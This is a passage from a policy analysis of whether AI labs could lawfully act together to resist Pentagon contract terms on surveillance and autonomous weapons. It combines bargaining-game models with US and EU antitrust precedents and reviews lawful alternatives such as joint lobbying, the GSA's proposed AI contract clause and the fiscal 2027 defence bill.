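The Pentagon gets all three labs for 35 instead of 65, and it could pay even less if the labs distrust one another. A lab that expects a rival to take the first offer would get 8 at most by refusing, so it would accept little more than 8 to go first. If every lab expects all the others to sign, each settles for 5, and the Pentagon pays 15, the same as in separate bargaining. The better offer could also be a concession other than money, such as OpenAI's control over its own safeguards, as long as the other labs did not get it too.

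The offer works best if the labs have no time to talk. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley note that the party making such offers can prevent communication with "exploding offers", which expire quickly, and that the scheme is unlikely to work if its targets can communicate easily. But their analysis had a gap, which Segal and Whinston corrected. In their reply, *Naked Exclusion* (2000), Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley accept the correction and stress that such contracts are profitable only under limited conditions.

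Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion*, had people play the game for money to test the role of communication. When the seller had to make every buyer the same offer, letting the buyers talk made exclusion less likely and the offers more generous. When the seller could treat buyers differently, it responded to communication with divide-and-conquer offers. Talking among the labs would therefore help most if the Pentagon also had to give them equal terms. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, finds that the effect of banning unequal offers depends on whether each party becomes more or less eager to trade as others trade. The labs probably become more eager, since every signature leaves the rest with less leverage.

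*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) reports an experiment in which a leader could take from one of two players and give part of the proceeds to the other. The leader failed only if both resisted, and resisting was costly. Repeating the game helped less than one would expect from the grim trigger. Leaders still divided the players at least half the time, because they could punish too, and a favoured player who had resisted became their next victim. Communication made this substantially less common, especially when the favoured player announced an intention to resist. OpenAI was the favoured player in the Pentagon dispute, and it announced that it supported Anthropic's red lines but also that it wanted to sign a deal.

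Penalties lower S, the payoff from holding out alone. When Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, he wrote that no military contractor "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", as Duffy quotes him. If such a threat reduces S in the stag hunt from 0 to −4, a lab needs to be 86% sure that its partner will hold out before doing so itself, instead of 67%. S does not appear in the repeated-game condition, so a group whose members already trust each other could survive the threat, but a group that is still forming probably could not.

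### Pledges, publication, staff and inspectors

A conditional pledge would remove the fear of holding out alone. Each lab would promise to refuse contracts without the agreed term, but the promise would bind only once enough labs had made it. In a stag hunt, the pledge would nearly solve the problem, because signing is safe whatever the others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, the labs would still want to break the pledge after it took effect, so it would need a penalty larger than T − R, such as a forfeited deposit worth more than 4. No court would enforce that penalty if the pledge broke antitrust law.

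It is hard to decide how many labs must sign the pledge before it binds them. If one of the three labs in the example has already signed with the Pentagon, the other two gain only 5 by bargaining together, compared with the 50 that all three could gain. The pledge should therefore require the signature of every lab that can do the work, but this lets the least interested lab veto it. The labs are also not bound while signatures are coming in, and the Pentagon can use that time to make its first offer.

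A pledge about contracts would also need a condition that outsiders can check, such as three named companies having signed an identical text. OpenAI's charter contains a conditional promise with a vaguer condition, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). OpenAI promises to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. The quoted passage doesn't specify who decides which project qualifies.

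Publishing the terms would let labs discover a softer deal before the next renewal, but they cannot publish the terms of classified contracts on their own. Publication might also help the Pentagon, because a divide-and-conquer strategy can depend on the targets seeing one another's offers. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer show in *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers* (2016) that the strategy fails if the targets cannot see those offers and do not read an unexpected offer as a sign that the others have received better ones. In the example, the second lab accepts 8 only because it knows the first has signed. Their later article, *Private contracting with externalities* (2017), extends the result to other settings, including labour relations.

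In 2026 the Pentagon announced which labs had signed, which put pressure on the rest. Most of the terms stayed secret, so no lab could tell how much its rivals had given up. The labs would do better to publish any promise before they sign, while it can still reassure the others.

The threat of resignations reduces T, since a lab that loses its best researchers gains less from a contract. If resignations would reduce T by more than 4, the first payoff table becomes a stag hunt. Invezz's *Anthropic-Pentagon standoff unites industry, exposes AI’s new fault lines* (2026) calls the employees' open letter a "rare show of unity", but the signers did not promise to leave, and few are known to have done so. Employees also face their own stag hunt, because one who resigns alone loses a job and does the company little harm. They could pledge to resign only if enough colleagues join them, but many will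 never learn what a classified contract contains.

An outside inspector could read every lab's contract and report only whether it includes the agreed term. The labs could then punish one that broke the agreement sooner, without learning anything else about its contract. They already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety that could act as an intermediary. Felstead lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members, but not xAI, the first lab to accept the Pentagon's clause. An inspector would also need permission to read classified contracts, and the Pentagon has no reason to help its suppliers enforce an agreement against it.

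### Models of races between AI developers

The same two games appear in research on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most tasks. Abraham and colleagues model two countries that each choose a careful or an accelerated pace. The winner gets A and the loser gets B, and if either country accelerates, the added danger lowers both payoffs by c. A careful country beats an accelerating one with probability x, which is less than half.

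Accelerating against a careful rival therefore raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain exceeds the cost c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game like the stag hunt, and both can stay careful if each expects the other to. With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 0.3, the gain is 16, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if they put the cost at 10 and a coordination game if they put it at 20.

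A joint stand might become stable without any new agreement if OpenAI and Google came to think that misuse of their models would harm them more than they had assumed. In the repeated version of the model, restraint is easier to sustain when the race is unlikely to end soon. A lab that expects the contest over AI to be settled within three years has little reason to care about the next contract renewal, so its δ is lower.

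The models also stress verification, since a country cannot punish acceleration it fails to detect. That point applies directly to secret contracts.

In the race model, the danger falls on both countries, so each has a selfish reason for restraint. Most of the harm from mass surveillance would instead fall on the people under surveillance, and a lab that broke with the others would be affected only through its own moral concerns and the reactions of its staff and customers. The model's countries are also identical and equally well informed, while the labs differ in what they want and what they know. Finally, the model has no outside party with money to offer one side and penalties for the other, as the Pentagon had in the last week of February.

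## What antitrust law forbids

A conditional pledge, a deposit that a defector forfeits and an inspector who reads every contract would all help the labs hold out together. They would also provide written proof that competing companies had agreed on the terms on which they would sell. US antitrust law forbids many agreements of that kind. In the closest precedent, a group of lawyers in Washington jointly refused in 1983 to work for a government buyer until it raised their pay. The buyer gave in within two weeks, but the Supreme Court later ruled against the lawyers.

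### When similar behaviour becomes an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only where at least two parties agree, so a single lab may generally refuse to sell to the Pentagon for any reason. Competitors may also behave alike, because the Supreme Court held in *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954) that parallel conduct does not by itself amount to an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that point to an agreement before a case can go ahead.

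Lawyers call such facts "plus factors". An important one is conduct that would hurt a company unless its competitors did the same. In a stag hunt, a lab benefits from holding out only if its rival does too, so a refusal by both OpenAI and Google could look like the result of an agreement even if there was none. Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 is easier to explain as its own decision, because it held out without any assurance from the others and was harmed as a result.

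An agreement does not have to be written. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients. He asked them to make cheaper cinemas raise their ticket prices and stop showing double features. The distributors largely went along, and the Supreme Court inferred an agreement among them without direct evidence that they had discussed it. If Anthropic had sent Google, OpenAI and xAI a letter like this about its two exceptions, and all three had then insisted on the same exceptions, a court could have drawn the same inference.

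An invitation to collude can lead to enforcement even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. Its chief executive had used a call with investors to tell its only rival the terms on which Valassis would end a price war. A lab that announced "we will refuse if the others do" would be making a similar offer, though about uses rather than prices. Altman's statement on CNBC that other companies "independently agree with" OpenAI's red lines was safer because it described separate decisions.

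Courts read the Sherman Act to forbid only unreasonable restraints, as the Supreme Court explained in *State Oil v. Khan* (1997), one of the opinions in Lumen Learning's *Cases* (2014). Once there is an agreement, they use one of two main tests. Under one, the rule of reason, a court weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. A Justice Department speech quotes Justice Louis Brandeis, who in 1918 told courts to look at the facts peculiar to the business and its condition before and after the restraint.

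Under the per se rule, courts skip that inquiry. The rule covers agreements that almost always harm competition, mainly price fixing, bid rigging and dividing up markets, and defendants cannot justify them by showing that their prices were fair. An intermediate test, often called a "quick look", is a shorter version of the rule of reason for agreements whose harm is obvious without a study of the industry. The choice of test would largely decide whether a court considered the labs' reasons for bargaining jointly.

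### The lawyers who refused the District of Columbia

The District of Columbia has to provide lawyers for criminal defendants who cannot afford one. In 1982 it did so in about 25,000 cases. Salaried public defenders generally took the most serious felonies, and the city paid private lawyers by the hour for the remaining 85% or so. About 1,200 private lawyers had registered for this work, but most appointments went to about 100 "regulars", who earned almost all their income from these cases, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990).

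The hourly rates had not changed since 1970, although consumer prices had risen by 147%. In 1983 private lawyers with less than two years' experience typically charged $64 an hour in large cities, about twice what the regulars received in court. But the low pay had not produced a shortage of lawyers. In its brief to the Court, the Federal Trade Commission (1989) pointed out that the lawyers' own counsel had conceded that defendants were adequately represented before the boycott.

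| Hourly rate | In court | Out of court |
|---|---|---|
| Paid from 1970 to September 1983 | $30 | $20 |
| Strike committee's aim | $55 | $45 |
| Passed by the city council on 20 September 1983 | $35 | $35 |
| Mayor's promise of later support | $55 | $45 |

The lawyers' association first tried persuasion. In March 1983 the council's chairman introduced a bill to raise the rate to $35. Nobody testified against it, but it did not pass. In early August the mayor told the association's officers that he sympathised but had no money. On 11 August about 100 lawyers resolved to take no new cases after 6 September unless their fees went up, and most of them signed a petition saying so. One of their leaders also wrote to 40 law firms that had offered free help, urging them not to provide it if a boycott began.

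On 6 September about 90% of the regulars stopped accepting cases. New defendants kept arriving, the public defenders could not keep up, and few lawyers from the big firms volunteered. On 15 September the heads of the criminal justice system warned the mayor that the system would reach a crisis early the next week. He met the strike leaders that day and offered them an immediate raise to $35. They accepted on 19 September, the council passed the increase unanimously the next day, and the regulars went back to work on 21 September. The FTC estimated that the raise cost the city $4–5 million a year, about as much as it had paid these lawyers in all of 1982.

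The FTC filed a complaint that December. An administrative judge found the alleged facts true but dismissed the case because "there was no harm done", since city officials thought the higher fees were beneficial. The FTC's commissioners overruled him. A federal appeals court then sent the case back for proof that the lawyers had market power, meaning enough control over supply to force up the price.

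In January 1990 the Supreme Court sided with the FTC. All nine justices agreed that neither the lawyers' cause nor their wish for new legislation exempted the boycott from the Sherman Act. Six of them also held that it was illegal per se, so the FTC did not have to prove market power. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the Court, reasoned that the lawyers had been competitors, each free to accept or decline the city's rates, until they raised the price by agreeing to withhold their services.

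Stevens was willing to assume that the old rates were unreasonably low, that higher pay had improved the defence of poor people, and that without the boycott the rates would have stayed the same at least until Congress amended the federal law that capped them. None of this mattered, he wrote, because judges do not decide whether a price-fixing agreement is socially useful. He also described the city as the only customer for this kind of work, but did not excuse the boycott on that ground. Galbraith's countervailing power was therefore not a legal defence here, though it may be a good economic argument for organising against a monopsonist.

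The FTC's order only prohibited another boycott of this kind. Labs that broke the law in a federal procurement could face far worse.

### Why the free-speech defence failed

The lawyers argued that their boycott was political expression. They relied on *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), in which the Supreme Court had protected a boycott of white merchants by black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, who were demanding equal treatment. Stevens, who had also written that opinion, replied that the residents sought no special advantage for themselves, while the lawyers' immediate goal was higher pay. The lawyers' publicity and lobbying remained fully protected, but their joint refusal to work was not.

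As a compromise, the appeals court had said the First Amendment required the FTC to prove that the lawyers had real economic power, because their boycott also carried a message to the public. Stevens answered that every boycott carries a message, since the participants have to agree on their demands and then tell the target about them. He compared the per se rule to a ban on stunt flying over crowded areas. A skilled pilot may do no harm, and may even trail a streamer with a political slogan, but the state can enforce the ban without proving that a particular flight was dangerous.

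A footnote in Stevens's opinion is a particular problem for the labs. The lawyers had said they were defending their clients' constitutional right to counsel, much as a lab might say that a ban on mass surveillance defends Americans' right to privacy. Stevens wrote that an exemption for sincere constitutional concerns would allow "the government's contractors in nearly all areas" to escape antitrust law by relying on their own theory of what the government owes its citizens.

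Justice William Brennan, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissented from the per se ruling. He thought the city might have given way to political pressure. The lawyers had set up picket lines and handed out press kits, at least 19 articles had appeared in major newspapers, and *The Washington Post* had endorsed their cause. Officials who already wanted to raise the fees could now do so without angering voters. Brennan argued that a fee increase won by persuasion would not violate antitrust law, so the FTC should have to show that the lawyers had market power.

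Justice Harry Blackmun went further. The city could have ended the boycott at any time by ordering members of the bar to represent defendants for free, and he thought sellers have no economic power over a buyer that can compel them to work. The labs could make the same argument, since Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. But a majority of the justices did not accept it even for lawyers, who have an established duty to serve the courts. Brennan's test would not clearly help the labs either. In February 2026 a joint refusal would have left the Pentagon with no American developer willing to sell it a frontier model on its terms, which looks very much like market power.

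### A refusal over uses instead of price

The lawyers wanted more money, while AI developers taking a joint stand on surveillance or autonomous weapons would not directly ask for any. Stevens stressed in another footnote that the case involved price fixing as well as a boycott, and that Brennan's examples of group boycotts outside the per se rule concerned other kinds of restraint. The decision therefore does not settle how a court should treat competitors who refuse a government customer only over how it may use their product.

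*FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986) is probably the best guide. A group of dentists had agreed not to send patients' X-rays to dental insurers, which wanted them in order to check whether treatments were necessary. The dentists said insurers would misjudge cases from X-rays alone and patients would suffer. The Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule, which it said it had generally reserved for boycotts by powerful firms trying to stop suppliers or customers from dealing with a competitor. It still condemned the agreement after a fairly short analysis, because the agreement kept insurers from getting a service they wanted and that competing dentists might have provided. Labs that jointly refused the government permission for all lawful uses would be in a similar position.

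The dentists' safety argument also failed, for a reason the U.S. Supreme Court had set out in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competitive bidding would tempt engineers to cut corners and so endanger the public. The Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition improves quality and safety as well as price, and defendants could not ask a court to decide otherwise for their industry.

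*Professional Engineers* is a very strong precedent against labs that defend an agreement by claiming that competition for Pentagon contracts is dangerous. It is a weaker precedent on what kind of agreement is illegal, because the engineers' rule stopped clients from comparing prices. The opinion, as reprinted by Lumen Learning, also supports a lab that acts alone. The Court considered it lawful for an individual seller to refuse to discuss price until it understands what the customer needs. Anthropic could therefore decline to sell Claude for a use it considers unsafe, but four labs could not easily defend an agreement to refuse such sales on the same ground.

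The best precedent on common contract terms is *Paramount Famous Lasky Corporation et al. v. United States* (1930), a U.S. Supreme Court case about the film industry. Ten distributors that controlled 60% of the business had agreed to supply cinemas only on a standard contract, which sent disputes to arbitration. If a cinema broke its contract with one distributor, the others could demand a deposit from it. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the distributors said the terms were reasonable and had taken six years of discussion to develop. The Court thought that arbitration might well suit the industry but still struck down the agreement. Motion Picture News (1930) reported in a headline that good motives could not evade the law.

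This analogy holds for the contract terms, since a clause that is sensible and unrelated to price can still be illegal if competitors jointly force it on their customers. But the film distributors also acted together to punish a customer for a dispute with any one of them. Labs that only insisted on the same ban in their own contracts would be doing less than that. Labs would be closer to the distributors if they all promised to cut off the Pentagon whenever it breached its contract with one of them.

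In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), designers and makers of women's clothing refused to sell to shops that stocked cheap copies of their designs. The guild sent inspectors into shops, listed those that did not cooperate, and fined members who sold to them. The Supreme Court held that the FTC did not need to hear evidence about how much harm the copying did. The Court wrote that the guild could not set up a private system of government to stop copying, even if copying had been illegal.

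The guild's boycott was aimed at competitors who made the copies, so the case is a weak analogy for labs that only refuse the Pentagon. The analogy becomes strong if the labs also refuse to work with cloud companies that host a defector's models, or with contractors that use them. The Court's complaint about private government also resembles the Pentagon's objection that companies should not decide how the military operates.

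### Cases that favour the labs

The Supreme Court has limited *Claiborne Hardware* to boycotters who do not "stand to profit financially from a lessening of competition in the boycotted market", so the case would help the labs most if they could show that they had nothing to gain. The residents of Claiborne County were customers of the merchants, while the labs are competitors selling to the same buyer. If all the labs refuse, none has to fear losing the Pentagon's business to a rival that accepts looser terms. A prosecutor could call that protection a commercial benefit, even though a lab that turns down a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars to keep its models out of surveillance seems to be making a sacrifice.

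Lower courts have sometimes gone further than *Claiborne Hardware*. In *Missouri v. National Organization for Women* (1980), a federal appeals court held that the Sherman Act did not cover a campaign to keep conventions out of states that had not ratified the Equal Rights Amendment. Missouri's hotels lost a lot of business, but the campaign's organisers had a political goal and did not compete with the hotels or with one another. The decision would protect civil-society groups that boycott an AI company over its military contracts much better than it would protect the AI companies.

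*United States v. Brown University* (1993) is more useful because it concerned competitors. The eight Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had agreed to give financial aid based only on need and to compare how much they would expect each family to pay. MIT argued that the agreement enabled more poor students to attend. An appeals court ordered a full rule-of-reason analysis that took this benefit into account. However, the benefit went partly to the universities' own customers, who gained wider choice, whereas a ban on mass surveillance would mainly benefit people outside the contract, and the customer does not want the ban.

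More recent law is less favourable. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), American universities asked for lenient treatment of their limits on benefits for student athletes, arguing partly that amateur sport served social purposes beyond commerce. The Supreme Court unanimously refused, citing both the engineers' and the lawyers' cases, and said that anyone who wants such an exception should ask Congress.

A narrow joint refusal over uses would therefore have a fair chance of avoiding the per se rule, but would probably fail under the rule of reason. The labs would have to explain how the restriction improves competition, but most of their reasons for the red lines concern privacy, the laws of war or the danger of letting competition decide. Their best argument is probably that unreliable weapons software from one lab would destroy military users' trust in every lab's models, so a common limit might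 make the whole product more attractive. They would have to show this, and a court would still ask why each lab could not test its own model and inform the buyer.

### Bidding rules, prosecution and damages

Selling to the federal government adds further risks. Many solicitations for fixed-price contracts require a certificate of independent price determination, in which the bidder certifies that it set its prices without consulting competitors. The bidder also certifies that it has not, for the purpose of restricting competition, communicated with competitors about whether to submit an offer or tried to persuade another company to bid or stay out.

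Suppose the Pentagon invites bids for a new classified system under an any-lawful-use clause, and three labs agree not to bid unless it removes the clause. A lab that later bids anyway may be unable to sign the certificate truthfully, even though the three never discussed price. A false certificate can expose a company to the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover three times its losses plus penalties. The Sherman Act applied to the agreements of 2025, but the standard certificate did not automatically apply because they were "other transactions" outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation.

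The Justice Department can also prosecute bid rigging as a crime. In one common form, bid suppression, competitors agree that some of them will not bid so that another wins. A joint refusal over how the labs' AI would be used differs because the labs are not choosing a winner and would all bid if the terms changed. Executives may still worry, because since 2004 the maximum penalties have been $100 million for a company, and $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual. In 2019 the department set up a Procurement Collusion Strike Force to look for collusion in public purchasing. The department usually reserves criminal charges for price fixing, bid rigging and market division, so a joint stand that did not involve price or bidding would more likely lead to a civil case.

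As a customer, the government can also sue for damages and recover three times its loss. In the earlier hypothetical example, bargaining together raised the labs' total payment from 15 to 65. If the Pentagon proved the overcharge of 50, the labs would owe 150, more than twice what they had received. Each lab could be liable for the whole amount, which gives a nervous member another reason to leave the group early. The loss would be harder to calculate for a clause that only limited uses, since the Pentagon would have to show what it had spent on replacements or paid for worse ones.

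### The agencies' policy since 2025

Antitrust enforcers have recently been hostile to businesses that jointly refuse to deal for reasons of principle. In June 2025 the FTC allowed two large advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, to merge on condition that the new company would not join agreements to keep advertising away from publishers because of their political views. Individual advertisers can still decide where their own advertisements appear. The FTC's order therefore applies the distinction between parallel conduct and joint bargaining to a dispute over values. It has limited weight as a precedent, because the companies accepted it to complete their merger and no court tested the FTC's theory.

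The agencies took a similar position in *Texas v. BlackRock*. In November 2024, Texas and other states sued the asset managers BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, accusing them of using their shares in competing coal companies to make those companies produce less, partly in the name of climate goals. In May 2025 the Justice Department and the FTC filed a statement supporting the states' legal theory, and in August a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. If enforcers do not accept lower carbon emissions as an excuse for jointly restricting supply, they are unlikely to accept limits on military AI as one. But the coal case is much more conventional, because it concerns an alleged cut in output that raised prices for everyone.

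Companies also have less official guidance than they used to. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they had issued in 2000, saying they were no longer reliable, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* (2026). Two Republican FTC commissioners objected, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, who later became the agency's chairman. Holyoak warned that businesses would be left "grasping in the dark", according to the law firm Pillsbury.

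On 23 February 2026, the day before Hegseth gave Anthropic its ultimatum, the agencies opened a joint inquiry into whether to issue new guidance. The Justice Department (2026) accepted comments until 24 April. The FTC asked for views on several topics, including "conditional dealing with competitors", which might cover promises that depend on what rivals do.

Felstead (2026) reports in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that several submissions asked for protection for joint safety work by AI labs. But at the end of June he still described new guidelines only as a possibility. Anthropic had asked for such guidance as early as 2024, according to his longer paper. Until the agencies issue it, a lab's lawyers have to rely mainly on old cases about lawyers, engineers and film distributors.

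### Felstead on a joint pause

Felstead's article concerns an agreement among AI developers to pause development, which raises similar legal problems. The Anthropic Institute had written that Anthropic would expect to slow or temporarily pause frontier development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead argues that an agreement to pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry but is also the most likely to break antitrust law, because companies that promise to stop developing and releasing products are restricting output.

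He uses a proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the legal risk depends on a scheme's design. Under their proposal, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would stop work on it, the others would pause work on similar models, and all would resume after fixing the problem. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal pact among the labs might be illegal per se. Separate contracts between each lab and the same auditor are easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still cause its competitors to stop work.

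Felstead's main point is that the features that make a pause effective also make it easier to prosecute. Commitments, notifications, verification and penalties are all evidence of an agreement and its terms. The same applies to the pledge, deposit and inspector that could keep developers to a joint stand on military uses.

A joint demand for limits on how models are used is narrower than a joint pause in development. The labs would keep developing models, compete on price and quality, and sell to everyone else, just as the Washington lawyers could have taken other clients. But if the Pentagon refused the terms, the labs would withhold their whole product from it, so the restriction of output would be complete for that customer.

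Felstead thinks a court might treat a carefully monitored pause more leniently because the risks are catastrophic and fall on people outside any transaction. The labs could make a similar argument about mass surveillance. Felstead still expects company lawyers to advise caution, since even a company with a good defence could face years of litigation, with claims for triple damages, class actions and suits by state attorneys general. A friendly federal administration could not stop the states from suing. He wants new guidelines to explain when a pause would fall under the rule of reason. He thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at defined danger points, because obeying a legal duty is not a conspiracy. He does not support a general exemption for AI labs.

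### European law

A joint stand that covered European defence ministries would also have to comply with EU law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition by their object or their effect. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. A collective boycott can be a restriction by object, in which case the European Commission need not prove that it had anticompetitive effects.

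Unlike the American per se rule, Article 101 allows companies to defend any agreement by showing that it brings benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. The Commission's 2023 guidelines list respect for human rights among the aims of "sustainability agreements" between competitors. The labs would still struggle to show that consumers get a fair share of the benefits. The consumer in this market is the ministry, which would get a product with fewer permitted uses, while the benefits would go mostly to the public.

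### Facts that raise or lower the risk

| Question | Higher risk | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The labs promise one another to refuse | Each lab decides alone and records its own reasons |
| How do they communicate? | They exchange draft terms, prices or plans to bid | They learn one another's positions from independent public statements |
| What do they demand? | Higher prices, an end to discounts, or wide control over the customer's work | One narrow limit on use, with prices left to each lab |
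| How do they enforce it? | Deposits, penalties or a shared inspector | Any lab can change its mind without consequences |
| Whom do they pressure? | Cloud hosts, contractors or labs that deal with a defector | Nobody besides the buyer |
| What do they gain? | More revenue, or protection from a rival with looser terms | Nothing commercial, with evidence of what the refusal costs them |
| How is the buyer purchasing? | By competitive bidding with a certificate of independence | Through separate negotiations, with no promises about bidding |
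| What else can the buyer get? | Every capable supplier has joined | Good substitutes remain available |
| How do they justify it? | Competition itself is too dangerous | The limit makes the product work better for its buyers |

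## Lawful ways to act together

The Washington lawyers broke the law by jointly refusing work, but they were free to lobby the city council together. AI labs can also lobby the government together, and they can coordinate in several other ways without jointly refusing work. Most of these give them less bargaining power than a refusal would, and some need the government's cooperation.

### Asking the government together

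The Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects competitors who jointly ask the government to act. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961), 24 railroads had run a publicity campaign against the trucking industry and helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill allowing heavier trucks. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply to the campaign, even though the railroads wanted to harm the truckers and had used front groups to conceal their role.

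*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) is closer to the labs' situation because it concerned sales to a government buyer. Large coal companies and the miners' union had lobbied the Secretary of Labor to set a minimum wage for firms selling coal to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity producer. The minimum wage made it harder for small mines to compete, but the Court protected this lobbying too. In 1972, the Court applied the same principle to petitions to agencies and courts.

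Labs can agree on the text of a bill, send a joint letter to a regulator or file a joint brief. If they persuaded Congress to ban the bulk analysis of purchased data about Americans, the ban would bind the Pentagon whichever lab it bought from. No lab could then win a contract by offering looser terms, so the labs would not need pledges or inspectors to prevent this.

The doctrine does not protect commercial pressure that accompanies a request, so labs may not jointly withhold their models while Congress considers their proposal. The doctrine also does not protect a "sham", such as a hopeless lawsuit that a company files only to burden a competitor.

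Talks with purchasing officials are riskier than talks with legislators. In *Whitten v. Paddock Pool Builders* (1970), a federal appeals court denied antitrust protection to a company that had tried to get its own product's specifications written into public tenders for swimming pools. Other appeals courts have refused to make an exception to that protection when the government is the buyer. Until the Supreme Court settles the disagreement, a joint letter to Congress about surveillance is safer than a joint meeting with the Pentagon about the next contract.

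Failure is easy to see because legislatures and agencies normally publish the rules they adopt. Two attempts to shape such rules in 2026 had different results.

### The GSA's contract clause

In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed an AI clause that would have let agencies use models for any lawful purpose. The draft also prohibited foreign AI components, even open-source data and research, according to Kramarczyk and Robbins in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) notes that the draft did not mention vendors' standard commercial terms, which GSA contracts typically include.

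The GSA at first allowed two weeks for comments. After companies asked for more time, it extended the deadline to 3 April and left the clause out of the next update to its standing contracts.

The Coalition for Government Procurement, an association whose members make a significant share of all sales through GSA contracts, sent a joint response, *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses of all kinds, sent its own comments, *Response to Proposed GSAR Clause* (Richards, 2026).

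On 17 June the GSA published a second draft, which it said reflected the comments, according to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). The new version covers only contracts in which a large language model will process government data. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists four other changes:

- Vendors no longer have to reveal trade secrets in their documentation.
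- A cap limits what a vendor can owe for decommissioning a system.
- The government must give written notice and a chance to fix a problem before it terminates a contract for cause.
- Vendors keep their rights in data they already had.

Companies that petitioned together thus won substantial changes within about three months without having to refuse a sale. But the four changes protect vendors' property and money, and none restricts what an agency may do with a model. Members of a broad trade association probably agree more easily on liability than on surveillance, since all of them face lawsuits and few make frontier models. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, the revision also left the vendors still covered by the clause with far more detailed and enforceable obligations than before.

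The GSA planned a public listening session for 14 July. On 3 August the same association, now called the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, commented again in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) calls the annual National Defense Authorization Act one of the few "must-pass" bills in Congress, which makes it a good vehicle for rules on military AI. The main proposal for fiscal 2027, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, began as a reaction to Anthropic's exclusion. Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced it on 8 June. Coons' office linked the bill to the Pentagon's attempts to "blacklist" companies that insisted on safeguards (*Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards*, 2026).

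The bill prohibited using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, to track or profile people in the United States without a warrant, or to use lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted the proposal, and the committee largely copied it into its version of the defence act, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee approved the whole act by 18 votes to 9, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026).

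The committee's text is more substantive than the Pentagon's existing directive on autonomous weapons. It requires a way for operators to intervene, records of how a system selected its targets, and a central register of failures and near misses. But it directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and its surveillance protections are less specific than those in other Democratic proposals.

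The surveillance ban in the Coons-Reed bill applied "regardless of the origin of the data used", which would cover phone locations that an analyst buys from a broker. But it exempted activities "conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law", so the Pentagon could again argue that existing law allowed the analysis. The bill also let the Secretary of Defense approve a weapon that no human continuously monitors, if the secretary found it safer than supervised alternatives and no defence committee in Congress objected within 30 days.

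The House took a more modest approach. Its committee would have given the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and required it to identify the people responsible for each use of force, as Basumallik and colleagues explain. The House version would also extend the weapons directive to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

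Support for the limits came mainly from outside the industry. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to both committees that federal law does not clearly stop AI weapons from killing without real human control. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, also asked Congress to include strong guardrails.

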